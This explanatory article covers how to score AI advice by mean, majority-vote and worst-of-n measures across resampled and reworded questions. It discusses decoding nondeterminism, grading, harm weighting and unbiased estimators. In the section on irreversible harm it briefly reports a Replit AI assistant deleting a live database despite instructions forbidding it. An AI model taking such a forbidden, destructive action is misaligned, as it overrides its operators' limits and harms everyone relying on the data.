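# Scoring AI advice by its average, majority or worst answer across repeated and reworded questions

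## Resamples, paraphrases and three ways to score advice

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. People ask them for advice on subjects such as medicines, money and law, and the same model may answer a question differently when someone repeats or rewords it. Anyone evaluating the advice therefore has to decide whether to score a single answer to each question or to collect several and score their average, the majority answer or the worst one.

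Suppose two medicines are dangerous in combination, and the right advice is not to take them together without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. An evaluator asks a model "Can I take these two together?" five times, each time in a fresh conversation. Four answers warn against the combination and the fifth says it is safe. Scoring by the average gives the model 80%. Scoring by the majority gives it 100%, because most of the answers are safe, and scoring by the worst answer gives it zero, because one is unsafe.

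Now suppose the evaluator asks once in each of five wordings ("Is it OK to combine them?", "Would it hurt to add the second one?") and again gets four warnings and one go-ahead. The scores are the same as before, but the danger may fall on different people. When the wording is fixed, everyone who asks once runs the same risk, about one in five. When the wording changes, one phrasing may draw the unsafe answer every time while the other four never do. Most people would then be safe, but the few who use that phrasing would get the unsafe answer however often they repeat it. To tell which of these is happening, the evaluator would have to repeat each wording several times.

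### The terms

A resample is another answer to the same wording, usually generated in a fresh conversation. A paraphrase is a rewording of a question that should leave the correct advice unchanged. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an added detail, such as a pregnancy, can change the correct advice.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-4.1-mini rewrite test questions and discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then checked that each remaining rewrite asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged that 92 to 98%, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing. Even a carefully checked set of paraphrases therefore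 probably contains a few that changed the question. These affect a score based on the worst answer most, because one faulty rewording is enough to fail a question. However, Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

The per-question success rate, written p in later formulas, is the probability that one answer to a given question is acceptable. In the medicines example, the five answers give an estimate of about 80%, but five are too few for a precise estimate. Single-sample accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers acceptably when it answers each one once. Its expected value is the mean of the per-question success rates, so scoring one answer and scoring the average estimate the same quantity, but averaging over many resamples makes the estimate less noisy. The other scores depend on how many answers the evaluator collects, which papers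 write as n or k.

| Score | What the evaluator counts | Other names | Medicines example, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | Questions with an acceptable answer, at one answer each | pass@1, mean accuracy | 80% on average; 0% or 100% on any one try |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions on which the most common of n answers is acceptable | self-consistency | 100% |
| Worst-of-n score | The lowest score among n answers to a question, averaged over questions | worst-at-k | 0 |
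| All-correct rate | Questions with all n answers right | pass^k | 0% |
| Best-of-n score | Questions with at least one right answer among n | pass@k | 100% |

The all-correct rate is the worst-of-n score for answers that can only be right or wrong. Evaluators can compute every row across paraphrases instead of resamples, as Faghih and colleagues do.

These scores were developed for different problems. Best-of-n came into wide use in 2021 with models that write computer code, where a programmer can run several candidate programs against tests and keep one that works. A person with five pieces of medical advice has no such test. Majority voting spread in 2022 under the name self-consistency, and was first used to improve a model's answers by sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the conclusion that most of them reach. The all-correct rate is more recent, and Bellibatlu, Singh and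 colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, credit it to tau-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents that use software tools while dealing with a user. Worst-at-k reached medical evaluation through HealthBench, a health benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who apply the score to their own clinical questions in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*.

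### Why the answers vary

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token, with ordinary settings at random in proportion to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next moves. It has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of passing the case to a human, 14.2% of asking a clarifying question and 1.9% of refusing the request. A customer who sent the same message repeatedly would be refused about once in fifty tries.

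Temperature controls how often the decoder picks a token other than the most probable one. In the toy case, halving it raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9% and cuts that of a refusal to 0.1%. Doubling it lowers the first to 45.3% and raises the second to 7.9%. The model computes each step from the text so far, including the tokens already picked, so an unlikely token near the start can change the whole answer. If an answer about two medicines happens to open with "Yes", the rest is likely to justify the yes.

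Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the decoder always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) instead of drawing at random. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a good deal of testing software relies on the output being the same every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

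The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, the last digits determine which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

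How much this matters depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. In the extreme case, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a short set of contest mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. On a larger mathematics set the same model varied by about one point, and with more precise arithmetic the variation almost disappeared. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical, but one test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt the fix.

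For advice, the numerical effect looks small compared with that of sampling. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent three clinical prompts to two small models, twenty times for each combination of model, prompt and settings. At temperature zero, with the machine handling one request at a time, every set of twenty answers was identical. When the machine was also handling other requests, four of twelve sets contained more than one text. In the case they describe, three versions of an answer about a deteriorating patient recommended the same action but differed in phrasing and in the type of shock they blamed. With sampling switched on, the two open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts out of 20. The third prompt, which asked only for a number from a patient's note, produced one text from one model and three from the other. Counting texts will overstate how much the advice varies,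 because different texts can give the same advice.

Evaluators of recent commercial models may have no way to turn sampling off. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a similar service, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows similar limits for OpenAI's reasoning models, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2 with its reasoning off. Even where a service allows evaluators to fix the seed, the number that starts off the random draws, doing so is no substitute for turning sampling off. As Bellibatlu and colleagues note, five runs with one seed are a single draw repeated. Users could still get answers from other draws that the evaluator never saw.

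Wording is a separate cause of variation, because different words are a different input and shift the probabilities from the first token on, at any temperature. Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout to rule out random draws, and their models still switched between right and wrong answers to what was essentially the same question. Some of that switching may come from numerical noise, which greedy decoding does not rule out.

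### Acceptable, correct and consistent

Every score in the table depends on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer is acceptable. The medicines example used right-or-wrong grading, which suits questions where acceptable and unacceptable answers are easy to tell apart, but much advice is harder to divide this way. An answer may warn against the combination but leave out the symptoms to watch for, or fail to ask what else the person takes.

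Wang and colleagues use both methods in their set of 2,069 clinical questions. They score an answer one or zero when a guideline forbids something outright, such as giving codeine to a child. For cases that need judgement, such as weighing interactions for a patient on many medicines, they use a graded rubric that lists the points a good answer should cover and gives each a weight. If the weights are five, four and three, an answer that covers only the first point earns five twelfths, or about 0.42.

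The choice between right-or-wrong grading and a rubric changes what a worst-of-n score means. With right-or-wrong grading, it counts the questions for which every answer was right. With a rubric, the lowest of five marks may belong to a dangerous answer or just an incomplete one, and a dangerous answer that is otherwise thorough can still score fairly well. This is a good reason to keep the absolute prohibitions out of the rubric, as Wang and colleagues do.

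Majority voting requires the evaluator to decide first which answers count as the same. Suppose two of five answers give the correct dose and the other three each give a different wrong dose. The correct dose wins with two votes if the evaluator counts doses, but loses three to two if a grader first marks each answer right or wrong and the evaluator counts those marks. Faghih and colleagues count the numerical answers themselves in mathematics but count grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) for factual questions, so "majority" means something slightly different in each half of their study.

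Graders also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, do the grading and compared its verdicts on 411 cancer-related criteria with those of physicians. On a measure of agreement where guessing earns 0.5, the model scored 0.601, while the physicians, each measured against the others, averaged 0.625. The model did nearly as well as the physicians, but the physicians were not far above guessing, and competent people will disagree about some of the answers that any score counts as unsafe.

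Consistency is separate from correctness. A model that approved the dangerous combination all five times would be perfectly consistent, and its average, majority and worst scores would all be zero. A worst-of-five score of zero can result from one bad answer or from five. Lowering the temperature can make answers more alike without making them better. If the unsafe answer is the most probable one, greedy decoding will give it to nearly everybody.

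Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small open models on tasks in a simulated patient-record system, five times per task. Ten of the tasks required the model to record an observation about a patient. At a temperature close to zero, each model sent identical requests in all five runs of each of these ten tasks, but Qwen3-4B passed every run and Llama-3.1-8B failed every run.

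## What the mean, the majority and the worst case each measure

### From one question to a whole test

Suppose a model's answers to a question are independent and its success rate on that question is p. The chance that all n answers are acceptable is then p^n. In the medicines example, p is about 0.8, so all five answers are acceptable about 33% of the time (0.8^5 = 0.328). The chance that at least one of the five is acceptable is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 99.9%.

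A test set has many questions, and p differs from one to the next. Averaging over the questions gives the scores for the whole set:

- single-sample accuracy = the mean of p
- all-correct rate = the mean of p^n
- best-of-n score = the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^n

Applying such a formula to the overall mean generally gives a different number from applying it to each question and then averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The difference can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One agent, built on GPT-5, succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every task had that same success rate, the agent would have succeeded three times out of three on 19% of tasks. It did so on 45.4%, because it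 could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for fresh conversations. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a log in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Apart from sampling noise, a problem's success rate hardly changed from session to session (a correlation of about 0.0007). Answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.40 when all the problems were pooled, but only because some problems are harder than others. Asking again inside one conversation is different, because the model computes its reply from text that includes its earlier answer.

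An evaluator can also compute an all-correct rate from graded marks. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does so by counting the tasks on which the lowest mark reaches a pass mark of 0.75. If marks run from 0 to 1, the worst-of-n score equals the all-correct rate averaged over every possible pass mark.

### How voting changes an error rate

With only two possible answers, the majority of n (taking n to be odd) is right whenever more than half of the answers are. The probability of that is the sum, over every whole number j from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

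C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers are right. If p is 0.6, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If p is 0.4, the figures are 32% and 15%. As n grows, the vote becomes certain to be right on every question where p is above one half and certain to be wrong wherever p is below it. The result is a version of the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, with model answers in place of jurors.

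Majority voting therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. A model that approves a dangerous combination of medicines 60% of the time will approve it 85% of the time after a majority vote over 25 answers.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer with 20% of the votes can win if the wrong answers all differ from one another. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of sampled answers, n, grows, the vote converges to the model's most common answer to each question, so majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. On a question where the most common answer is wrong but the right one occasionally appears, majority-vote accuracy falls to zero as n grows, while the best-of-n score rises to one.

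In a log of 500 problems with 256 attempts at each, about 27% of single answers were right. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, but its most common answer was correct on 45% of them. More than half of the problems that voting got right were therefore ones the model usually got wrong. Voting worked on those problems because the wrong answers were split among different answers, leaving the correct one as the most common. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.

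Knowing p is thus not enough to predict the result of a vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of 20 recorded answers, eight of them correct. Votes drawn from this pool are right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. An evaluator who recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong could not tell these cases apart.

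An average can also rise while answers to most questions get worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested majority voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of individual problems, respectively. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. If the questions were requests for advice, the gains and losses would usually affect different people.

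Stronger reasoning may make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected about 75,000 answers from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. This harmed voting less overall than the result suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the spread of answers could decide the vote.

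Deciding which answers count as the same can be difficult even in mathematics, and it is much harder for free-text advice. Bay and Yearick give no majority-vote figure for one set of competition problems because their program could not read the format of the final answers. For advice, suppose a good reply about two medicines should tell the person to call a pharmacist, avoid alcohol and watch for dizziness, and each of three answers leaves out a different point. Voting on whole answers gives a three-way tie, while voting on each point separately gives a complete reply that none of the three answers contained. If a grader first marks each answer as complete or incomplete, all three are incomplete and the majority result is a fail. Evaluators who report majority-vote accuracy for advice need to say which procedure they used.

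### Three models and three rankings

Three imaginary models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A has p = 0.8 on every question. Model B is always right on 75% of the questions and always wrong on the other 25%. Model C has p = 0.6 on every question.

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Majority of 25 | Worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.8 everywhere | 0.80 | about 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B: p = 1 on 75%, p = 0 on 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
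| C: p = 0.6 everywhere | 0.60 | about 0.85 | 0.08 |

B ranks second on single answers, last on majority votes and first on the worst of five. Its score is the same on all three measures, because repeating a question to B always produces the same result. Its rank changes because the scores of A and C change.

When answers are either right or wrong, all three scores are averages of a quantity that rises with p. For single-sample accuracy, that quantity is p itself. For a majority vote, it rises steeply around p = 0.5, and for the all-correct rate, it stays low until p is close to 1. So if one model has at least as many questions above every threshold of p as another model, it does at least as well on all three scores. This is why A never falls behind C. Two models can reverse order only if the one with more questions above the threshold changes as the threshold moves. This happens with A and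 B, since all of A's questions have p above 0.5, compared with 75% of B's, but none of A's have p above 0.9, compared with 75% of B's.

Whether the swap shows up in a score also depends on n. A model with single-sample accuracy m has an all-correct rate between m^n, if its success rate is the same on every question, and m, if it is always right or always wrong on each question. So a model with a lower mean can overtake one with a higher mean only if the lower mean exceeds the higher mean raised to the power n. B passes A at n = 2, where A's all-correct rate is 0.8^2, or 0.64. At n = 5, A's rate is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so a model that was always right on 35% of questions and always wrong on the rest would also beat A. With majority voting, C needs eleven answers per question to pass B.

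With more than two possible answers, a model's majority score also depends on whether its errors concentrate on the same wrong answer. One model can therefore have a higher majority score than another even if its chance of a correct answer, p, is lower on every question. Real models also change rank when scored by the all-correct rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents in business software, ranks GPT-6 Astra fifth on single attempts and second when all 20 attempts must succeed.

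### Two meanings of "the worst wording"

When an evaluator rewords the questions, each wording of each question has its own success rate. The evaluator can take the worst case over wordings in two ways, which can give very different numbers.

An evaluator can take each question's lowest score across its wordings and average those scores. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) did this with everyday requests, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases. Another model scored each answer by estimating the probability that it was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% across all eleven wordings and 9.38% on the worst wording of each request.

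Alternatively, the evaluator can run the whole benchmark with one wording at a time and report the lowest total score. This only makes sense when the same instruction precedes every item. *State of What Art?* (2024) uses this setup to compare roughly 175 instruction templates per task by their scores over many items, although it looks for the best template instead of the worst.

The average of each question's worst score across wordings can't exceed the lowest benchmark score under any single wording, because a question's worst score is never higher than its score under that wording. With just two questions and two wordings, the average of the worst scores can be as much as 50 points below that lowest benchmark score. If the model fails the first question only in the first wording and the second question only in the second wording, each wording scores 50%, but the average of the worst scores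 is 0%.

The lowest benchmark score is useful to a developer who has to choose one template for a product. It is less useful for advice, because people write their own questions. Cao and colleagues observe that real requests often have no separate instruction to hold fixed. A provider also could not simply warn people away from bad phrasings, because in the same study the three Llama models shared a worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the overlap across all seven models was close to zero.

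### Separating wording from chance

The lowest of eleven marks will be below the average whenever the marks vary by chance, even if all eleven answers came from the same wording. The fall from 29% to 9% therefore does not measure the effect of wording alone.

For right-or-wrong answers, the variance on one question is P(1 − P), where P is the success rate averaged over wordings. If p is the success rate on a single wording, this variance is the sum of the variance of p between wordings and the average of p(1 − p) within each wording. In the medicines example, the total is 0.16 whether all five wordings have p = 0.8 or four always get a safe answer and the fifth never does. The variance is all within wordings in the first case and all between them in the second.

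*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a fuller version of this split, with separate terms for the item, the prompt variant and the repetition. It also requires all prompt variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Otherwise the "wording" term also includes the effects of changes in those.

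To find out what rewording adds, an evaluator should compare n paraphrases with n resamples of the original wording. Suppose model A has p = 0.8 in every wording of every question. Its all-correct rate is 0.33 over five paraphrases and also 0.33 over five resamples of the original wording, so the whole fall from its single-sample accuracy of 0.80 comes from drawing five answers instead of one, not from rewording. In the case where one wording always fails, five resamples of a good wording are all correct but five paraphrases are not, and that difference is due to wording.

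If the original question is the phrasing that fails, the resamples and the paraphrases both score zero, and the control can't show the effect of wording. An original carefully written by an expert may also be easier for the model than a typical paraphrase. Repeating every wording several times solves both problems but requires several times as many answers.

A design that needs fewer queries repeats just two wordings. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used it on 25 language models acting as judges of other models' texts. Each judge saw an item twice under one instruction, then twice under a reworded one. The researchers subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on the identical instruction from its agreement across the two wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by amounts that ranged from 3.4 percentage points, when judges picked the more relevant of two passages, to 18.1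 points, when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. The subtraction can mislead when a model is already very inconsistent, because it has little agreement left to lose. In a discarded pilot, a wrongly set parameter lowered self-agreement to 0.864, which hid the effect entirely. The main published comparison therefore excludes cases where self-agreement was below 0.90.

How much of the variation comes from wording depends heavily on the task. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models rated a robot's progress from images, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the same wording was repeated and 0.52 when the wording changed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered open-ended prompts, and answers to the same prompt differed by only 0.04 in similarity from answers to paraphrases. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability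 in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and resampling accounts for 11%. For the number of ideas, the choice of prompt accounts for only 4% and resampling for 34%. None of these studies measures whether advice was acceptable, but they show that an evaluator cannot assume in advance how much wording will matter.

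The same reasoning applies to edits that change a question's meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. Paraphrases serve as the control for a change of meaning. Resamples are in turn the control for paraphrases, because the 14.1% includes any changes that plain repetition would have produced.

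### When the mean measures harm

There is a simple argument that someone worried about harm should use the mean. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question, spread evenly over the test set, and act on the answer. Model A gives 200 of them unacceptable advice and model B gives 250. B looks far safer on the worst-of-five score, at 0.75 against A's 0.33, so an evaluator who relied on that score would choose B, which misleads 50 more people. An evaluator who read A's 0.33 as a measure of harm would also conclude that 670 people were in danger instead of 200.

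More generally, the expected harm per person is the sum, over all questions, of

(share of people who ask the question) × (1 − p) × (severity of an unacceptable answer)

This formula doesn't include the number of resamples, n, because each user receives only one answer. Expected harm is a weighted average of failure rates, and when questions are equally common and equally serious, single-sample accuracy fully measures it. Milletarì and Kundu similarly call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance, because people should not have to repeat a request to get it done.

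Severity weights can matter more than the choice between mean and worst case. Suppose the questions that B always gets wrong are trivial, with a severity of 1, and all the others have a severity of 10. Expected harm per person is then 1.55 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is about six times as harmful despite its higher accuracy. The worst-of-five score also favours B, but only by coincidence, because the score would be the same if B's failures were the serious ones.

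Medical evaluators have begun to measure severity directly. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these errors leave out something the patient needed. Doing nothing in every case would carry a risk of severe harm in 37% of them, so the harm from advice should be compared with the harm from having none. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the likelihood and severity of harm on separate seven-point scales. Such ratings are a step towards estimating expected harm, but they cannot be put directly into the formula, because a rating of six need not mean twice as much harm as a rating of three.

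The argument also casts doubt on a popular way of explaining the all-correct rate. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and puts the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience at 2.2%. That figure comes from an estimate based on only ten trials; 0.8^8 is 17%. But the all-correct rate applies when eight people ask the same question, or one person asks it eight times, and eight users usually ask different questions. If their questions are a random draw, the chance that all eight get good answers is the mean of p, raised to the eighth power, and the expected number of users who get a bad answer is 1.6. Both figures are the same whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few questions.

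Harms do not always add up in this way, because sometimes one failure is enough. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention an AI assistant made by Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The first deletion harms everyone who relies on the database, and a second adds little. In such cases the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − p^n for n runs of the same task, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. With p = 0.99 and one run a day, it reaches 26% in a month. The appropriate n is the number of runs that will actually take place, which may be thousands, so an all-correct rate over five runs has the right form but probably the wrong n.

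The all-correct rate also suits tasks such as customer service, where a business needs the same request to succeed every time. However, *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the score, uses the average as its main measure for comparing agents.

Irreversible harm is a weaker reason to prefer the worst of n than it seems. A person can often correct a tax return but cannot undo a fatal overdose, so the overdose should have a much larger weight. But these harms still add up. Ten deaths are worse than one, and a model that causes them half as often is better. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Yet their own safety score also uses expected harm, since it subtracts from one the probability of a violation times its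 expected severity. They object to letting good performance elsewhere offset a catastrophe, and a limit on how often the gravest errors may occur answers that objection. Aviation has such a limit. The US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The lowest of five ordinary marks is a poor substitute for such a limit, since it may come from an answer that was only incomplete.

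The better argument for scoring by the worst of n answers is that one person may ask for many answers. Someone who wants permission to combine two medicines may keep asking until a reply says yes. If each answer has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that person has a 67% chance of getting an unsafe one within five tries, the same failure rate that A's worst-of-five score implies. People who ask again for other reasons, such as to check an answer, face different risks.

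Even when the mean measures total harm correctly, it also doesn't show whether errors are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails equally often but at random. A provider could find the questions B gets wrong and block them, but A has no fixed set of questions to block. B's errors are harder for the person asking to discover, though, because asking again always gives the same answer.

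### Who receives the majority answer

For majority-vote accuracy to measure the quality of the advice people receive, somebody has to take the vote. A provider can do this by generating 25 answers to each request and returning the most common one. Users then receive the voted reply, and its single-sample accuracy is the majority-vote accuracy of the underlying model. In the three-model example, C's error rate would fall from 40% to 15%, but the provider would have to generate 25 times as many answers. B's users would gain nothing. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, users would be worse off than before, and asking again would be less likely to reveal the problem because the voted reply rarely changes.

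A system can combine free-text answers without counting votes. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) evaluates councils in which several models work out a joint answer to questions about eye disease. Potential harm appeared in 33.2% of the answers from leading commercial models working alone, and the councils' rate was about 14 percentage points lower. Because the councils combined different models, a vote among repeated answers from one model may not bring the same improvement. The evaluation is still relevant to free-text advice because the researchers graded the reply that a doctor or patient would read.

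A chatbot user usually gets only one answer to a question, so majority-vote accuracy describes a system that the user doesn't have. A scores about 100% on it, while one in five of its users receives bad advice. The score still helps a provider decide whether to add a vote, because the difference between it and single-sample accuracy is how much voting would improve accuracy, which is about 20 points for A and none for B.

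## Estimating a worst case from a limited number of answers

The true all-correct rate depends on each question's success rate, p, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator has only a batch of graded answers to each question, and different ways of calculating a worst-of-n score from them can give results ten points apart.

### Counting sets instead of raising to a power

Suppose an evaluator collects N answers to a question and finds that c of them are right. The evaluator wants the chance that k new answers would all be right. The obvious estimate is (c/N)^k. A better one is

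C(c, k) / C(N, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of k answers, chosen from the N, that contain only right ones. With ten answers, eight of them right, and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five, and 56 of them are all right. The estimate is 0.22, whereas the obvious method gives 0.8^5, or 0.33.

The second figure would be correct if p were 0.8, which gives a 33% chance of five right answers in a row, but eight right answers out of ten don't establish that. A question with that success rate will sometimes give ten right answers out of ten and sometimes six, and taking the fifth power raises the estimate from lucky batches more than it lowers the estimate from unlucky ones. Over many batches of ten from such a question, the obvious estimate averages 0.41, while the set-counting estimate averages 0.33, the true value. Milletarì and Kundu also explain the bias by noting that the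 obvious estimate is equivalent to drawing k answers from the batch with replacement, and drawing a recorded answer twice is not the same as getting a new one.

The set-counting estimate is right on average but very imprecise for a single question. Its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.29 in this example, so it becomes useful only after the evaluator averages it over many questions. Even a perfect batch leaves uncertainty, which the usual formula for the standard error misses. If all ten answers are right, the estimate is 1 for any k up to ten and the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a question with a 74% success rate would produce ten right answers one time in twenty.

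For graded marks, the evaluator sorts the N marks from lowest, s(1), to highest, s(N). The worst-of-k score is then the sum, over i from 1 to N − k + 1, of

s(i) × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

The weight on each mark s(i) is the share of sets of k answers in which that mark is the lowest. If five answers have marks of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and k is 3, the three lowest marks get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst-of-three score is then 0.37, compared with a plain average of 0.64. When every mark is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to C(c, k) / C(N, k), where N is the number of answers and c is the number marked 1.

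Wang and colleagues estimated worst-of-k scores on 60 of their clinical cases, with ten answers to each. For each k from one to ten, they drew k of a case's ten marks at random, without replacement, and kept the lowest. This method has the same expected value as the formula, but its result depends partly on which marks are drawn. The formula averages over every possible draw, so it removes that noise without any new answers.

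Drawing with replacement causes a larger problem. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method for reasoning models on three years of a mathematics contest, with 16 answers to each problem. Its worst-of-k score was based on drawing k of the 16 answers with replacement, so a problem with c right answers scores (c/16)^k on average. At k = 16, a draw contains about ten different answers on average and has a 36% chance of missing any particular one. A problem with one wrong answer among its 16 therefore scores 0.36, although the worst of those 16 answers is wrong. The model trained with the paper's method got 77.5% of single answers right and scored 52.6% on worst-of-16. The share of problems with all 16 answers right must be lower than 52.6%, unless the answers to each problem were either all right or all wrong.

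Zhang and colleagues state that their statistic uses replacement, and since they treat every training method the same way, their comparison between methods is still informative. But the 52.6% figure is not comparable with a worst-of-16 score computed without replacement. The two calculations differ less when k is well below N. With 15 right answers out of 16 and k = 4, drawing with replacement gives 0.77 and drawing without replacement gives 0.75.

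### More questions or more answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that the evaluator might have asked. Uncertainty about the model's average score then has two sources: the test might have contained easier or harder questions, and the model might have given different answers to the same ones. With M questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

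(variance of p between questions + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / M

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second term in the brackets, while adding questions reduces both. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, collecting four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

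The all-correct rate behaves similarly. The table below uses Miller's evenly spread success rates and compares two ways of collecting more answers, starting from one answer per question for the mean and five per question for the all-correct rate over five answers.

| Total answers | Mean: more answers per question | All-correct rate: more answers per question | Either score: more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
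| Twice as many | variance falls 33% | falls 34% | falls 50% |
| Four times as many | falls 50% | falls 46% | falls 75% |
| Unlimited | falls 67% | falls 55% | falls 100% |

For the same total number of answers, then, adding questions is better than collecting more answers to each one. However, a worst-of-five score needs at least five answers to each question, so 3,000 answers cover 3,000 questions for the mean but at most 600 for the worst of five. Questions can also cost far more than answers. A new question about medicines may need a pharmacist to write it and a doctor to agree on what a good reply contains, whereas another answer to an old question needs only some computing.

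Each additional answer takes more computing, because it has to be graded as well as generated. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts about 900 tokens to generate an answer and another 900 for a model to grade it. Testing 90 prompts 100 times each takes about 16 million tokens per model, compared with about half a million for testing each prompt three times.

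A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent evidence. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for the grouping of attempts by task gave 7.3. More attempts per task would keep shrinking the first figure towards zero, even though the test still had only 20 tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) avoids this mistake. To get an interval, it repeatedly draws 15 tasks with replacement from its set of 15, keeping all five attempts at each task together. Intervals computed over single attempts would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower. The same procedure works for a worst-of-n score if the evaluator computes each question's score first and then resamples the questions.

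Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so five paraphrases each of 100 questions count as 100 independent questions rather than 500. Miller examines a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

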